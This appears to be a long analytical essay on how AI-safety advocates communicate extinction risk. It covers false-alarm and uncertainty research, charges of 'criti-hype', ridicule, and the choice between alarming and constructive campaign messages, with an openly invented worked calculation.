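Campaign groups could test whether a frightening message prompts more people to act when it also includes a specific bill and an account of a similar law that passed. They already email their supporters, and could randomly choose who gets the message with these additions and who gets it without them. Both versions would include a link for contacting a legislator, and the group would count how many people used it in each.

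The test would need a lot of people, because few recipients of any email act on it. Suppose 2% of people who got the first email contacted a legislator and 3% of those who got the second did. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the test would need about 3,800 people for each version. The people on a campaign's mailing list are also more worried and more active than most, so the winning email might not work on anyone else. But they are the people the campaign most needs to move from worry to action.

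## How alarm can cost credibility

Alarming messages can destroy readers' trust in the group that sends them, and a campaign email can't move people who no longer trust its sender. Readers may lose trust if the predicted disaster doesn't happen or if they suspect that someone profits from their fear. A warning can also clash with what its audience believes about the world, and reporters can make the people who give it look ridiculous.

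The best evidence is about false alarms and comes from weather forecasting. False alarms reduce trust, though not drastically, and it helps to tell people how likely the danger is. The evidence on the other three problems is thinner. Critics of the September 2026 coverage clearly distrusted the people giving the warnings, but that doesn't show what ordinary readers thought.

### False alarms

Carnation, a town in Washington state, has had so many false evacuation alarms that people have stopped leaving. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, the mayor drove to the evacuation site each time and found that "nobody's coming up". One resident said she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, although she knew waiting was probably the wrong decision. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) describes how warnings in general become less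 effective over time at getting people to prepare when many of them prove false.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) studied the problem with a game about icy roads. Students managed a road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Each night they could spend $1,000 on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the roads froze. A computer gave them a temperature forecast and advised them whether to salt. The best policy was to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20%, because 20% of $5,000 is $1,000.

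The researchers made the computer more cautious for some students than for others. The roads froze on 18 of the 60 nights. *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, LeClerc's doctoral dissertation (2014), gives the detailed results.

| Chance of freezing at which the computer advised salt | Warnings | False alarms | Freezes missed | Average trust (1–6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.33 |
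| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.76 |

Even with the best policy, nearly two-thirds of the warnings were false alarms. When a disaster would do much more harm than the precaution, a sensible forecaster will often warn of things that don't happen. Joslyn said of hurricanes that "there are always going to be false alarms", in an interview quoted by the University of Washington.

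Students trusted the computer more when it gave fewer false alarms. But the computer they trusted most missed 11 of the 18 freezes, and overall they made the choices it recommended only as often as students who got no advice.

Slightly reducing false alarms did not significantly change how well students made decisions or how often they followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing to the advice improved both and raised average trust from 2.49 to 2.74, about a quarter of a standard deviation.

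The same reasoning applies to AI. Someone who thinks a disaster could kill everyone should warn about it even if it is unlikely, and so should expect to look wrong most of the time. But the students saw the roads freeze on 18 nights, which reminded them why the warnings existed. People who hear warnings about human extinction will never get that kind of reminder, because nobody would survive the event.

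Warnings about smaller failures can come true, and the Hugging Face break-in seems to have made AI-safety advocates more believable to some of the people in Engagious's focus groups. The evidence from real evacuations is also more encouraging than Carnation suggests. LeClerc cites research in which most people who had fled a hurricane unnecessarily were willing to leave again. He also cites a study in which drivers tolerated a warning system's false alarms better when they could see what had caused them.

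### Why a safe year doesn't refute a 10% risk

Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the next decade at more than 10%. Suppose that he had said exactly 10%, and that the risk is the same every year. The yearly risk *h* must then satisfy

(1 − *h*)¹⁰ = 0.9,

which makes *h* about 1.05%. If Hubinger is right, there is a 99% chance that any given year will pass safely, so a safe year is what he should expect.

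A reader might think that Hubinger and a sceptic who puts the risk at zero are equally likely to be right. A safe year is certain if the sceptic is right and 99% likely if Hubinger is, so one safe year should lower the reader's confidence in Hubinger only from 50% to 49.7%, and ten should lower it to about 47%. If the risk grows as AI improves, early safe years should lower it even less.

This protects Hubinger from an unfair criticism, but it also makes his estimate almost impossible to test. Weather forecasters make thousands of forecasts, so anyone can check whether it rained on about one in ten of the days they gave a 10% chance of rain, but there is no such check for extinction forecasts. A sceptic can fairly ask why anyone should find the estimate persuasive now if ten uneventful years would not disprove it.

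Many people will remember only that a man from an AI company said AI might kill everyone, and notice that it didn't. Jacob Coxon made this more likely when he wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His sentence will still be defensible in 2031 because it says "could", but a mocking columnist will probably leave that word out. Within weeks, the Irish Times had turned Hubinger's ten-year timeframe into a deadline of 2030.

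Some past AI forecasts also failed by expecting progress too soon. Prospect notes that some researchers in the 1950s expected machines to think like humans within a couple of decades. A computer didn't beat the world chess champion until 1997, and it was built specifically for chess. This history gives readers some reason to doubt confident dates, but it is a poor guide to how fast AI is advancing today.

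Critics can also blame a source for a prediction that someone else made. Bode says the New York Times presented Coxon's resignation as a rebellion that would "change everything". Sixteen days after Coxon announced the resignation, Bode wrote, "Spoiler: nothing changed." Coxon's own warning was about the end of the decade, but readers of Bode's article could easily conclude that events had already proved Coxon wrong.

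### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

Advocates may worry that admitting how little they know will make them sound incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this concern in five experiments with 5,780 people.

In the first experiment, one group read that Britain had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that there was some uncertainty and that the number "could be somewhat higher or lower". Participants then rated the number and the people who had produced it.

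Across the first four experiments, giving a range around a number lowered trust in the source by only 0.03 standard deviations, while saying explicitly in words that the number was uncertain lowered it by 0.21. The difference was larger for trust in the number itself, which fell by 0.15 with a range and 0.55 with words. Vague words may make people imagine a bigger error than the true one, whereas a range shows them how big the error could be.

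The fifth experiment took place on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers of an article about the labour market answered questions. Some had seen an unemployment rate of 3.9%, and others the same rate with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. The range made readers see the figure as less certain, but didn't significantly change their trust in it or in the statisticians.

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, concluded in its summary of *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers*, by van der Bles and colleagues, that expressing uncertainty in numbers to the public is "fine". This is probably right for unemployment but less certain for extinction, because the study covered facts about the past and present, not forecasts. The two group forecasts of AI catastrophe that The Irish Times compared were also far apart, at 0.38% and 30.5%. The forecasters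 were answering different questions, but a reader who saw the figures together might decide that nobody knows anything, as the philosopher Carissa Véliz did.

Still, that reader would have learned something true. If an advocate gives her only the higher figure and she later finds the lower one, she may wonder what else the advocate left out.

### The charge that doom sells AI

Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that depends on the hype the critic claims to oppose. The critic accepts a company's exaggerated account of what its product can do, then describes the consequences as a nightmare.

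Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* gives an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta benefits when investors believe its technology is very good at making people buy things. Doctorow calls this imaginary power a "mind-control ray". A critic who warns that Meta can control people's minds repeats the sales pitch, even if she hates the company.

Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies the idea of "criti-hype" to AI and says that people warn of ruin "when they're selling something". Pull the Plug's Jones used the word similarly, for companies that advertise their power by criticizing themselves. Vinsel's version is broader because it doesn't require bad faith. A researcher who sincerely fears superintelligence could still be helping an AI company raise money.

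Vinsel later made a related complaint about academics. The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarizes his argument that many critics of technology denounce its harms in public but study the latest hyped inventions, which few people use yet and which aren't causing present harm.

Several critics made similar charges about the coverage in September 2026. Bode thinks doomsday talk helps technology companies overstate what their software can do and distances executives from their bad choices. He also says it distracts the public from regulators who no longer function. In France, Prévost's *L'IA va tous nous tuer* ("AI is going to kill us all") (2026) called the coverage a journalistic failure and a media panic that delighted the industry.

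Writing in Prospect, Philip Ball blames a myth that Silicon Valley has cultivated for years, of brilliant men who build things nobody else can understand. To people who believe it, a warning from one of these men sounds like proof of his genius. Ball adds that optimists and doomers are more alike than they seem, because both proclaim how powerful AI is.

Another version of the charge concerns regulation. In *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, published on the conservative site NewsBusters, Bonilla (2026) accused the "Elitist Media" of campaigning for regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to control it. Bode, from the other end of politics, has much the same suspicion and predicts many protectionist AI laws in 2027.

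The suspicion is reasonable in principle. A safety test that costs $10 million is a minor expense for the largest AI companies but could stop a small competitor from releasing anything. A large company might welcome a law requiring that test even if it did little for safety. Whether that has happened depends on the details of particular laws, and neither Bode's article nor the charge from NewsBusters names one. Some proposals would hurt the largest companies most, such as the ban on superintelligence that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed. OpenAI and Anthropic would have little reason to want that ban if they were only trying to keep out competitors.

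### Warnings that cost the speaker money

Many of the best-known warnings came from people with no AI product to sell. Nick Bostrom, who published *Superintelligence* in 2014, is a philosopher, and Stephen Hawking was a physicist. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky work for a nonprofit, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak more freely.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, refused to promise his silence when he left, although the company threatened to cancel the equity of departing employees who wouldn't. He expected to lose most of his family's wealth. Kelsey Piper exposed the threat, and OpenAI later withdrew it.

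Coxon's case is more disputed. Bode says Coxon spoke up only after making "a small fortune", but gives no figure. Bode also mocks him for having spent just four months at Anthropic. That short stay partly supports Coxon. Technology companies usually make employees stay longer before they own their promised shares, so he may have given up a lot by leaving so early.

A sacrifice is good evidence that someone is sincere, but people have given up fortunes for mistaken beliefs, so it is weak evidence that the person is right. Advocates outside the industry also have their own interests, such as selling books, keeping donors or being credited with predicting the danger.

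The charge is also hard to test because almost anything a company does can seem to fit it. Sam Altman can be accused of protecting his product when he plays down the risk and of advertising it when he stresses the risk. His decision not to take OpenAI public in 2026, which he reportedly attributed to safety questions, fits the advertising theory less well, since a company that spread fear to attract investors would presumably take their money. But he might have had other reasons for waiting.

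Readers can start to doubt a warning without settling any of this. Conservatives in Engagious's first focus groups, for example, doubted warnings from AI executives. Whether an event such as the Hugging Face break-in happened doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

### Messages that clash with a worldview

A warning can also fail because accepting it would be too upsetting. Many people believe that people mostly get what they deserve. A message that innocent children will suffer because of what others have done contradicts this belief, and they may find it easier to doubt the message than to give up the belief.

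Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer tested this idea on climate change in *Apocalypse Soon?* (Feinberg, 2011). Their first experiment involved 97 Berkeley undergraduates, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows*. Among students who strongly believed in a just world, a dire message made them more sceptical about climate change if it offered no solution, and less sceptical if it did.

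In the second experiment, researchers tried to change how strongly people believed in a just world. According to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, 45 people unscrambled sentences before answering questions about the climate. Half got sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", meant to strengthen the belief, and the rest got sentences with the opposite meaning.

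These studies had only 142 participants between them, far too few to measure reliably how a message's effect varies between kinds of people. The original researchers later joined a team that called the first studies underpowered and proposed new experiments with 6,860 people (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021, *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*). The 2011 result is an interesting hypothesis, but the evidence is too weak for advocates to plan a campaign around it.

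A much larger experiment suggests that slightly more alarm may neither help nor hurt. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* involved 10,527 people. Some read that scientists agree that humans are changing the climate, and others also read that scientists agree it is a crisis. Both messages corrected mistaken beliefs about what scientists think, and mentioning a crisis had no added effect. The messages worked better on right-leaning people and on those with less trust in climate scientists, who were expected to be the hardest to persuade.

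When a message clashes with an audience's views, some campaigners would change the message to suit the audience. In a 2010 experiment on 41 students, those who liked the status quo became more willing to help the environment when they read that doing so was patriotic and would protect the American way of life. Kim, Stanley and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with 567 Americans in *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, and the patriotic message made no such difference to what people said they intended to do.

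The patriotic message may have affected how many petitions participants signed. Kim and colleagues estimated that 49% of strong supporters of the status quo would sign most of the petitions after the message, compared with 34% without it. Among people unhappy with the status quo, 47% would do so after the message, compared with 61% without it. Neither difference held up in further checks, so both could be due to chance. If they are real, the two effects were similar in size but opposite in direction.

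### When a warning acquires a party

Coxon seems to have run into this problem on Fox News. He said that President Trump could be "a great person to make a deal" with China and agreed with him that people had exaggerated the dangers of global warming. Both remarks might have reassured a conservative viewer that worrying about AI doesn't make you a liberal.

They had the opposite effect on Bode, who took them as a sign that Coxon "might just not be a reliable narrator". He also complained that no journalist had asked Coxon how he voted. A person's vote has no bearing on whether AI can escape human control, but few people can judge that question for themselves. Many will therefore look at who else believes the warning and whether they trust those people on other subjects.

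If that happens often enough, concern about AI becomes a way for people to show which party they support. A Republican who accepted the warning would then risk seeming disloyal, however good the argument was. Trump's description of the fears as a hoax makes this more likely, as does the growing gap between liberals and conservatives in YouGov's polls, while the forum that Sanders shared with Steve Bannon makes it less likely.

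A polling gap between liberals and conservatives doesn't prove that party loyalty is the cause, because the two groups also disagree about business, regulation and China. Researchers could test the effect of party loyalty by showing people the same warning and randomly changing who gives it. If Republicans believed it from Steve Bannon but not from Bernie Sanders, the difference would be due to the speaker, since the argument was the same.

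### Ridicule

Bode's article includes a photo of Coxon captioned "nice hat, dude" and says Coxon was barely at Anthropic long enough to learn the lunch menu. Bonilla calls the fears on the evening news "hysterical". The Dossier calls the stories Tarbell funds "doomer dispatches".

The label "doomer" is useful to critics because it describes a temperament. Calling Coxon a doomer implies that he would predict disaster whatever the facts were, which gives critics a reason not to look at them. The label also groups together people who disagree. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence would kill everyone, while Hubinger's estimate of "more than 10%" leaves room for a good chance that humanity survives.

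It's easier to mock people who have said something odd. Hinton suspects that today's AI may already be conscious, which very few cognitive scientists believe, according to Prospect. A reader who finds that absurd may also dismiss his warning about extinction, even though a machine could be dangerous without being conscious. Bode even writes as if Coxon's main fear were that software has "gone sentient", though the posts that Prospect quotes don't mention sentience.

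Ridicule could still spread the idea. Someone who had never heard of Coxon before reading Bode would learn that a researcher had resigned from a leading AI company because he thought AI might kill everyone. If agenda-setting depends on the amount of coverage, a mocking article adds to that amount. The reader may also remember the claim after forgetting that Bode made fun of it. This resembles what psychologists call the sleeper effect, in which a message sometimes becomes more persuasive over time as people forget why they distrusted its source. The effect doesn't appear reliably, and it requires a message that was convincing in the first place. An article might produce it if it includes Coxon's reasons, but probably won't if it only discusses his hat.

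None of the experiments on AI coverage by Bingaman, Dobber, Hoes and their colleagues included an article that made fun of the person giving the warning, so they can't show how such ridicule affects readers. A study of this would have to measure separately whether readers took the danger more seriously and whether they trusted the person less, because both could happen at once.

Ridicule may also affect people who never read the article. A researcher at an AI company who saw how Bode and Townhall treated Coxon might decide to keep quiet. The next warning could then come from someone who minds ridicule less but isn't necessarily better informed.

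### Trust in advocates and trust in executives

Polls on AI measure trust in companies more than trust in advocates. Gallup found that Americans had become less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly, which could help or hurt Yudkowsky. People who distrust OpenAI might turn to its critics, or they might stop listening to anyone who talks about AI. Reuters/Ipsos, Quinnipiac and YouGov repeated questions in 2026 about AI and its dangers, but none of those series tracked trust in advocates, so they can't show whether the September coverage made advocates more or less believable.

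The closest experiments measured the credibility of the Oxford student Johanna's articles and, in Dobber and colleagues' study, trust in journalism. Neither measure shows what readers thought of the people who warn about AI.

A pollster measuring trust in advocates would also have to decide who counts as one. Hubinger, who warns about extinction, works for Anthropic, and Amodei, who warns about swarms of AI agents, runs it. A question about "AI experts" would group them with Yudkowsky, who thinks nobody should build the kind of AI their company is trying to build.

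## How advocates can choose between negative and constructive messages

Campaign groups that consider advanced AI dangerous disagree about what to tell people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) warns bluntly of extinction. The Seismic Foundation prefers to start with concerns about jobs and children. Other groups pay popular online creators to explain the subject to audiences the groups couldn't reach themselves.

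None of them seems to have published how many members of the public it moved to act, so an advocate choosing between these approaches has to guess. A simple calculation can at least show which guesses matter most.

### Blunt warnings of extinction

MIRI wants governments worldwide to shut down work on the most capable AI systems. In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI argues that policymakers will pass strong enough laws only if they understand that AI smarter than humans and with goals that conflict with ours would kill everyone, "including their children". MIRI expects politicians who see AI as an ordinary industry to bargain over it like any other and reach a useless compromise.

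People had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic and save its credibility. It refused, mainly because it wants a worldwide halt and doubts that a mild message could ever persuade anyone to agree to something so drastic. Another reason is that many other groups already make moderate requests, and MIRI says many of those groups' staff privately agree with it. It also thinks audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them. MIRI accepts that people may "discount" it or stop inviting it for a while.

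The approach has attracted attention. Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and led to questions at a White House briefing, according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024). In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) reported that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* had reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list and that its authors' interviews had drawn millions of views. Journalists either loved the book or dismissed it. Members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking.

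MIRI acknowledged in its fundraising appeal that it couldn't yet assess the book's impact with confidence and needed to hire someone to measure which arguments worked.

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, MIRI president Nate Soares offers the book's endorsements as evidence. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, and five praised it strongly. He admits that most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and that the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so in public. The endorsements show that some serious people will publicly endorse a blunt warning, but not how ordinary readers respond to one.

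By June 2026 MIRI had widened its coverage. Its *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a daily news service that also covers jobs, privacy and "slop" (low-quality AI content). MIRI hopes that readers who come for those subjects will be more willing to consider its views on extinction.

### Jobs and children first

The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists, thinks most people should hear about everyday harms first. Part of its argument is that when few voters care much about an issue, lobbyists and officials largely settle it among themselves, so wide but shallow support for regulation achieves little. Trippenbach and colleagues at the foundation want voters to care enough about AI that politicians feel pressure to act, and they expect that pressure to produce rules that also reduce the most severe risks.

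They also think the case for extinction risk is hard to follow because people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in two years, but most people would guess much less. A forecast that depends on such growth can therefore seem absurd even to someone who accepts every step of the argument.

People can easily connect AI to their worries about work and family. In Seismic Foundation's survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025, 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. But when researchers asked about important problems in general, AI ranked below war, climate change and unemployment. In *On the Razor's Edge*, the foundation's press release about the survey, founder Sander Volten says people care about AI because they have begun to see what it will do to their own lives.

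Jobs and children also did best in Seismic's own message test, and extinction did worst. According to the forum post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, extinction also did worst in a British trial that Social Change Lab ran in March 2026 with 3,467 adults. On the trial's index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored highest at 100, job losses scored 58 and extinction scored 14. Seismic's test, run in the United States, had no environmental messages, so it can't show how well they would do there. An advocate who decides to start with near-term harms still has to find out which one matters to the audience.

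The post also compares two campaigns. PauseAI drew about 300 people to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town got more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. The comparison is unfair to PauseAI, because attending a march takes much more effort than signing a petition. The petitioners also had a nearby target they could defeat, which may explain their success better than the subject of their campaign does.

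Advocates should be more cautious about the post's claim that public concern over losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. The post attributes this claim to Seismic, but Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, say such concern held steady at around 60%. The polls may have asked different questions. Either way, the disagreement makes the reported fall weak evidence that warnings about extinction put people off.

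### Paying for someone else's audience

ControlAI, a British campaign group, got just over 8,000 views in total on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and the first months of 2026. One video it paid for on another channel got 1.6 million, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. ControlAI also sponsored an episode of SciShow, Hank Green's science programme, which got 1.8 million views.

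Other groups are trying the same approach. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a digital media accelerator, whose application form lists a budget of $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship supported about a dozen experienced creators for eight weeks and required 60% of their work in that time to be about AI's effects on society. They could meet that quota without mentioning extinction. One fellow, Janet Oganah, posts mainly about work and jobs, and about 70% of her TikTok audience are women. She said the fellowship made her notice "who is not in the room".

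Creators appeal to advocates partly because their audiences trust them. MIRI's impression is that people take the danger more seriously when they hear about it from someone they already follow. But creators have their own views. Green told the Inquirer that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us", though he takes the other side seriously and interviewed a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It* on his personal channel. His viewers may trust him partly because he says things like that.

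Opponents can also attack advocates over their funding. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Viewers should know who paid for a video, just as NBC's readers should have known who paid its reporter.

### A calculation with invented numbers

Choosing whether to emphasize extinction or job losses is different from choosing between a negative message and a constructive one. A story about job losses can be entirely negative. MIRI warns of human extinction, but it also proposes a draft treaty as a remedy, though critics may doubt that the treaty would work.

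So consider two stories about the same danger, one that only alarms and one that also describes a workable response. Suppose an advocate wants people to contact a legislator. The result is roughly

people reached × share persuaded × share of those who act − supporters lost.

A person counts as "persuaded" only if the story changed their mind, since people who were already worried aren't a gain. All the numbers in this table are invented.

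| | Alarming story | Constructive story |
|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1,000,000 | 300,000 |
| Share persuaded | 4% | 3% |
| People persuaded | 40,000 | 9,000 |
| Share of those who act | 1% | 5% |
| People who act | 400 | 450 |

The constructive story gets 50 more people to act than the alarming one, although it persuades fewer than a quarter as many. But a small rise in the share of the alarming story's converts who act would erase that lead. The two stories tie if 450 of its 40,000 converts act, which is 1.125%. If the alarming story also drives away 100 people who would otherwise have acted, it needs 550 to tie, or 1.375%. An advocate who is unsure whether the true share is 1% or 1.5% can't say which story is better.

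The case for the constructive story depends heavily on the assumption that its audience is five times as likely to act. With these figures for reach and persuasion, the constructive story does worse than the alarming one whenever that ratio is below about 4.4, even if the alarming story has no other benefits. If 1% of both groups acted, the alarming story would lead 400 people to act, compared with 90 for the constructive story.

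An advocate could also add the remedy to the alarming story. Suppose this made the story a little duller, so that it reached 900,000 people, but raised the share who acted to 1.3%. It would then move 468 people to act, more than either of the other two options.

### Which of these numbers anyone has measured

Reach is the easiest to measure, because websites count views and cinemas count tickets. *The AI Doc*, a documentary about the dangers of AI, sold around 80,000 tickets in its first 10 days, its makers told MIRI. Whether alarm brings a bigger audience is much less clear. In the Upworthy experiments, frightening words slightly reduced clicks. But Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that one of his videos flopped until he replaced the word "blackmail" in its title with "murder", after which it got 10 million views. That is only one video,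 and it may have succeeded for other reasons.

Experimental estimates of persuasion depend on how researchers ask about it. In a pilot experiment by Wilson, participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks, and 79% then said they were more concerned. Using 79% instead of 4% in the calculation would raise the alarming story's total from 400 to 7,900. But those participants were judging for themselves whether their views had changed, and experiments with control groups have mostly found small changes.

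The share of readers who act is close to a pure guess. More than a quarter of the participants in Social Change Lab's trial signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence than a stated intention. But they were shown the petition at the end of a study about AI, and the figure covers all participants, whichever harm they read about. This is weak evidence of how many newspaper readers would look up a legislator's phone number. No study has found anything close to a fivefold difference in action between alarming and constructive stories about AI.

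Nobody has measured how many supporters advocates lose when they tell an alarming story. The number is probably small most of the time and occasionally very large. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home, OpenAI's Chris Lehane was among the industry figures who blamed incendiary rhetoric from "doomers". An account in the name of the alleged attacker had posted about *If Anyone Builds It*. This doesn't show that the book caused the attack, but an advocate could lose far more than 100 supporters by being associated with the attack.

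The right numbers also change with the news. In its first newsletter after Jacob Coxon's resignation, MIRI wrote that "the global conversation on AI has begun". Quinnipiac found that nearly three-quarters of Americans already express some concern about AI and human survival. If that is right, another alarming story has fewer people left to persuade, and a story that gives worried people something to do becomes more useful.

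### Awareness, votes and laws

An advocate who only wants people to know about the danger can compare the stories by number of readers and ignore what those readers do afterwards. By that measure the alarming story is better, with 40,000 readers to the constructive story's 9,000. Awareness alone could be a sensible aim for a group whose subject is little known, but it is harder to defend once the subject has been on the evening news for weeks.

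The effect on elections depends on where persuaded voters live and what else they care about. Four hundred changed votes could decide a close local race, but not if they were spread across a country. Most of these voters won't change their vote unless AI matters more to them than prices or immigration, and very few voters ranked AI that high in June 2026. That low ranking is the best argument for Seismic's approach, because voters already care about jobs and children.

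To pass a specific law, advocates also need people to ask for the same thing. Suppose an advocate wants a bill that would make companies let outsiders test their most capable models. Again using invented numbers, say a story about extinction moves 400 people to act, and half of them ask for the bill while the rest demand a total ban. A story about children and chatbots moves 450, but only a fifth ask for the bill, because most want age limits. The extinction story therefore brings the bill 200 supporters, and the chatbot story brings it 90. If the bill were about age limits, the chatbot story would bring it far more supporters than the extinction story.

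Supporters of starting with near-term harms reply that narrow campaigns can lead to broad laws. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* gives the example of Molly Russell, a British girl who died after Instagram showed her harmful content. Her father's campaign began with children and social media, and Britain ended up with the Online Safety Act, which places a wide range of duties on platforms and lets ministers extend them. Rules about chatbots might similarly create inspectors and reporting duties that a later government could apply to more dangerous systems. The post concedes that this overlap between chatbot rules and rules for more dangerous systems is its least proven claim.

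### Legislators and researchers

A legislator can introduce a bill, so persuading one may be worth more than persuading thousands of readers. Warnings about extinction seem to work better on legislators than on the public. According to the same post, which argues against using such warnings on the public, a three-person ControlAI team used them to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians from different parties to back AI safety measures.

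A story from Soares supports this. At a dinner with an elected official, the boldest thing the other guests would say was that future AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that their worries were much bigger and included superintelligence wiping out humanity.

The evidence is less clear when a bill is at stake. SB 1047 was a California bill that, in Soares's description, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened and passed it, but the governor vetoed it. A friend of Soares who helped write the bill thinks it was slightly too controversial and might have survived if it had asked for less. Soares thinks it asked for too little. In his view, politicians found it "fishy" that people who believed everyone was about to die would respond with annual paperwork. He admits that the outcome fits both explanations.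 His friend adds that even if bluntness worked in 2025, it might not have worked in 2023.

Unlike most viewers, researchers can check technical claims, and they may permanently stop listening to an advocate who gets one wrong. MIRI keeps talking to technical people partly because it wants someone to hold its arguments to a high standard, although it doesn't expect to convince most AI experts. A message aimed at researchers is more likely to lack evidence than a remedy. A title with "murder" in it might put off the few hundred people best able to judge whether the danger is real, even if it attracts a million teenagers.

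An advocate can tell these audiences different parts of the same case, but can't stop one audience from hearing what another was told, because legislators also read newspapers and researchers also watch YouTube. If a group talks to parliamentarians about extinction and to parents only about chatbots, a reporter will probably compare the two messages.

### What honesty rules out

The calculation doesn't account for whether a message is true. If honesty were one more factor in it, a large enough audience would justify any lie. It works better to rule out dishonest messages first and use the calculation only to compare the rest.

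It isn't obvious where that limit falls for an advocate who thinks extinction is likely but talks only about jobs. Everything the advocate says may be accurate, and they may sincerely care about unemployment too. Nobody can mention all their beliefs in every conversation. Trippenbach and colleagues have also been open about their strategy, which they explain in a published paper.

But someone who sees an advertisement about jobs won't have read the paper. A doctor who suspects lung cancer would be telling the truth by saying only that quitting smoking saves money, but the patient would still feel deceived on learning what the doctor suspected. A reasonable test is whether the audience needs to know the advocate's unstated belief to make its decision. A worker can judge a retraining scheme without knowing what its supporters think about superintelligence. If an advocate asks the same worker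 to support a worldwide halt to AI development for the sake of jobs, the worker needs to know the advocate's real reason, because someone concerned only about jobs might prefer unemployment pay to a halt.

MIRI objects to groups whose staff, it says, agree with it in private but water down the message in public. Its own StopWatch covers jobs in the hope of leading readers to the topic of extinction, which could look like the same practice, but MIRI openly states what it believes about extinction, including in the title of its best-known book.

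Overstating the danger is dishonest too. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, everyone on Earth will die, and that they are not exaggerating for effect. If they believe this, they are being honest, though they could still be wrong. An advocate who puts the risk at 10% but repeats the title of their book as a slogan is being dishonest. Spartz says he took the word "murder" in his video's title from a detail in the research paper the video described, but the paper reported an experiment. The video's title misleads anyone who thinks it means a chatbot has killed someone.

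Hopeful messages can break the same rule. One of the creator videos made with ControlAI was called "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". It counts as constructive because it offers a remedy, but it is hard to imagine how anything a viewer does in 17 seconds could stop AI from killing them.

Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, a blog post about *If Anyone Builds It*, points out that moderates and MIRI both refuse to adjust their beliefs for publicity, and that each side also thinks its own message is better publicity. They can't both be right about every audience. An advocate who found the honest message less effective would have to use it anyway, or find an honest way to make it stronger.

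Confidence is one way to do that. Soares argues that listeners copy a speaker's attitude, so people who sound ashamed of their fears teach others to find them shameful. He distinguishes confidence from arrogance, which he accepts can annoy people. A commenter on the forum copy of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* thought the benefit comes mostly from personal confidence in general. If so, someone who thinks the risk is 5% can say so as firmly as Soares says everyone will die.

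### When a journalist calls

Advocates who talk to a reporter choose what to claim, what evidence to offer and what to ask for. The newsroom decides nearly everything else, including whether the story runs.

An advocate's claim should still be clear and accurate when quoted alone, because a journalist may use only one sentence from a 40-minute interview. A newspaper can garble an estimate, as the Irish Times did with Evan Hubinger's, but that is less likely if the number, the time period and the word "could" are in the same short sentence. The advocate should also mention that other informed people give much lower figures.

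The best evidence is something a reporter can check without trusting the advocate. The published reports on the Hugging Face break-in are more useful than a personal estimate of the chance of extinction, and they give a cautious editor less reason to drop the story. MIRI offers journalists a media kit on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so a hurried reporter at least doesn't have to rely on memory.

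Advocates who propose a remedy should say who ought to do what. "Congress should require outside tests before a company releases a model like this one" gives the reporter a question to put to Congress and to the company, while "We need to take this seriously" gives them nothing to follow up. The reporter may still leave the remedy out of the story.

Editors usually choose the headline and picture, often without giving the advocate or the reporter any say. The newsroom also picks the other people in the story and decides whether the advocate sounds like a scientist or a crank. Advocates have more control over the text when they write an opinion article, but an editor normally still writes the headline. An advocate can pay a creator to cover a topic, but payment can't secure sincere agreement, as Green's remarks show.

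After publication, an advocate can ask for a correction if the story gets a date or a number wrong. A complaint about tone is much less likely to succeed, and it may discourage the journalist from calling again.
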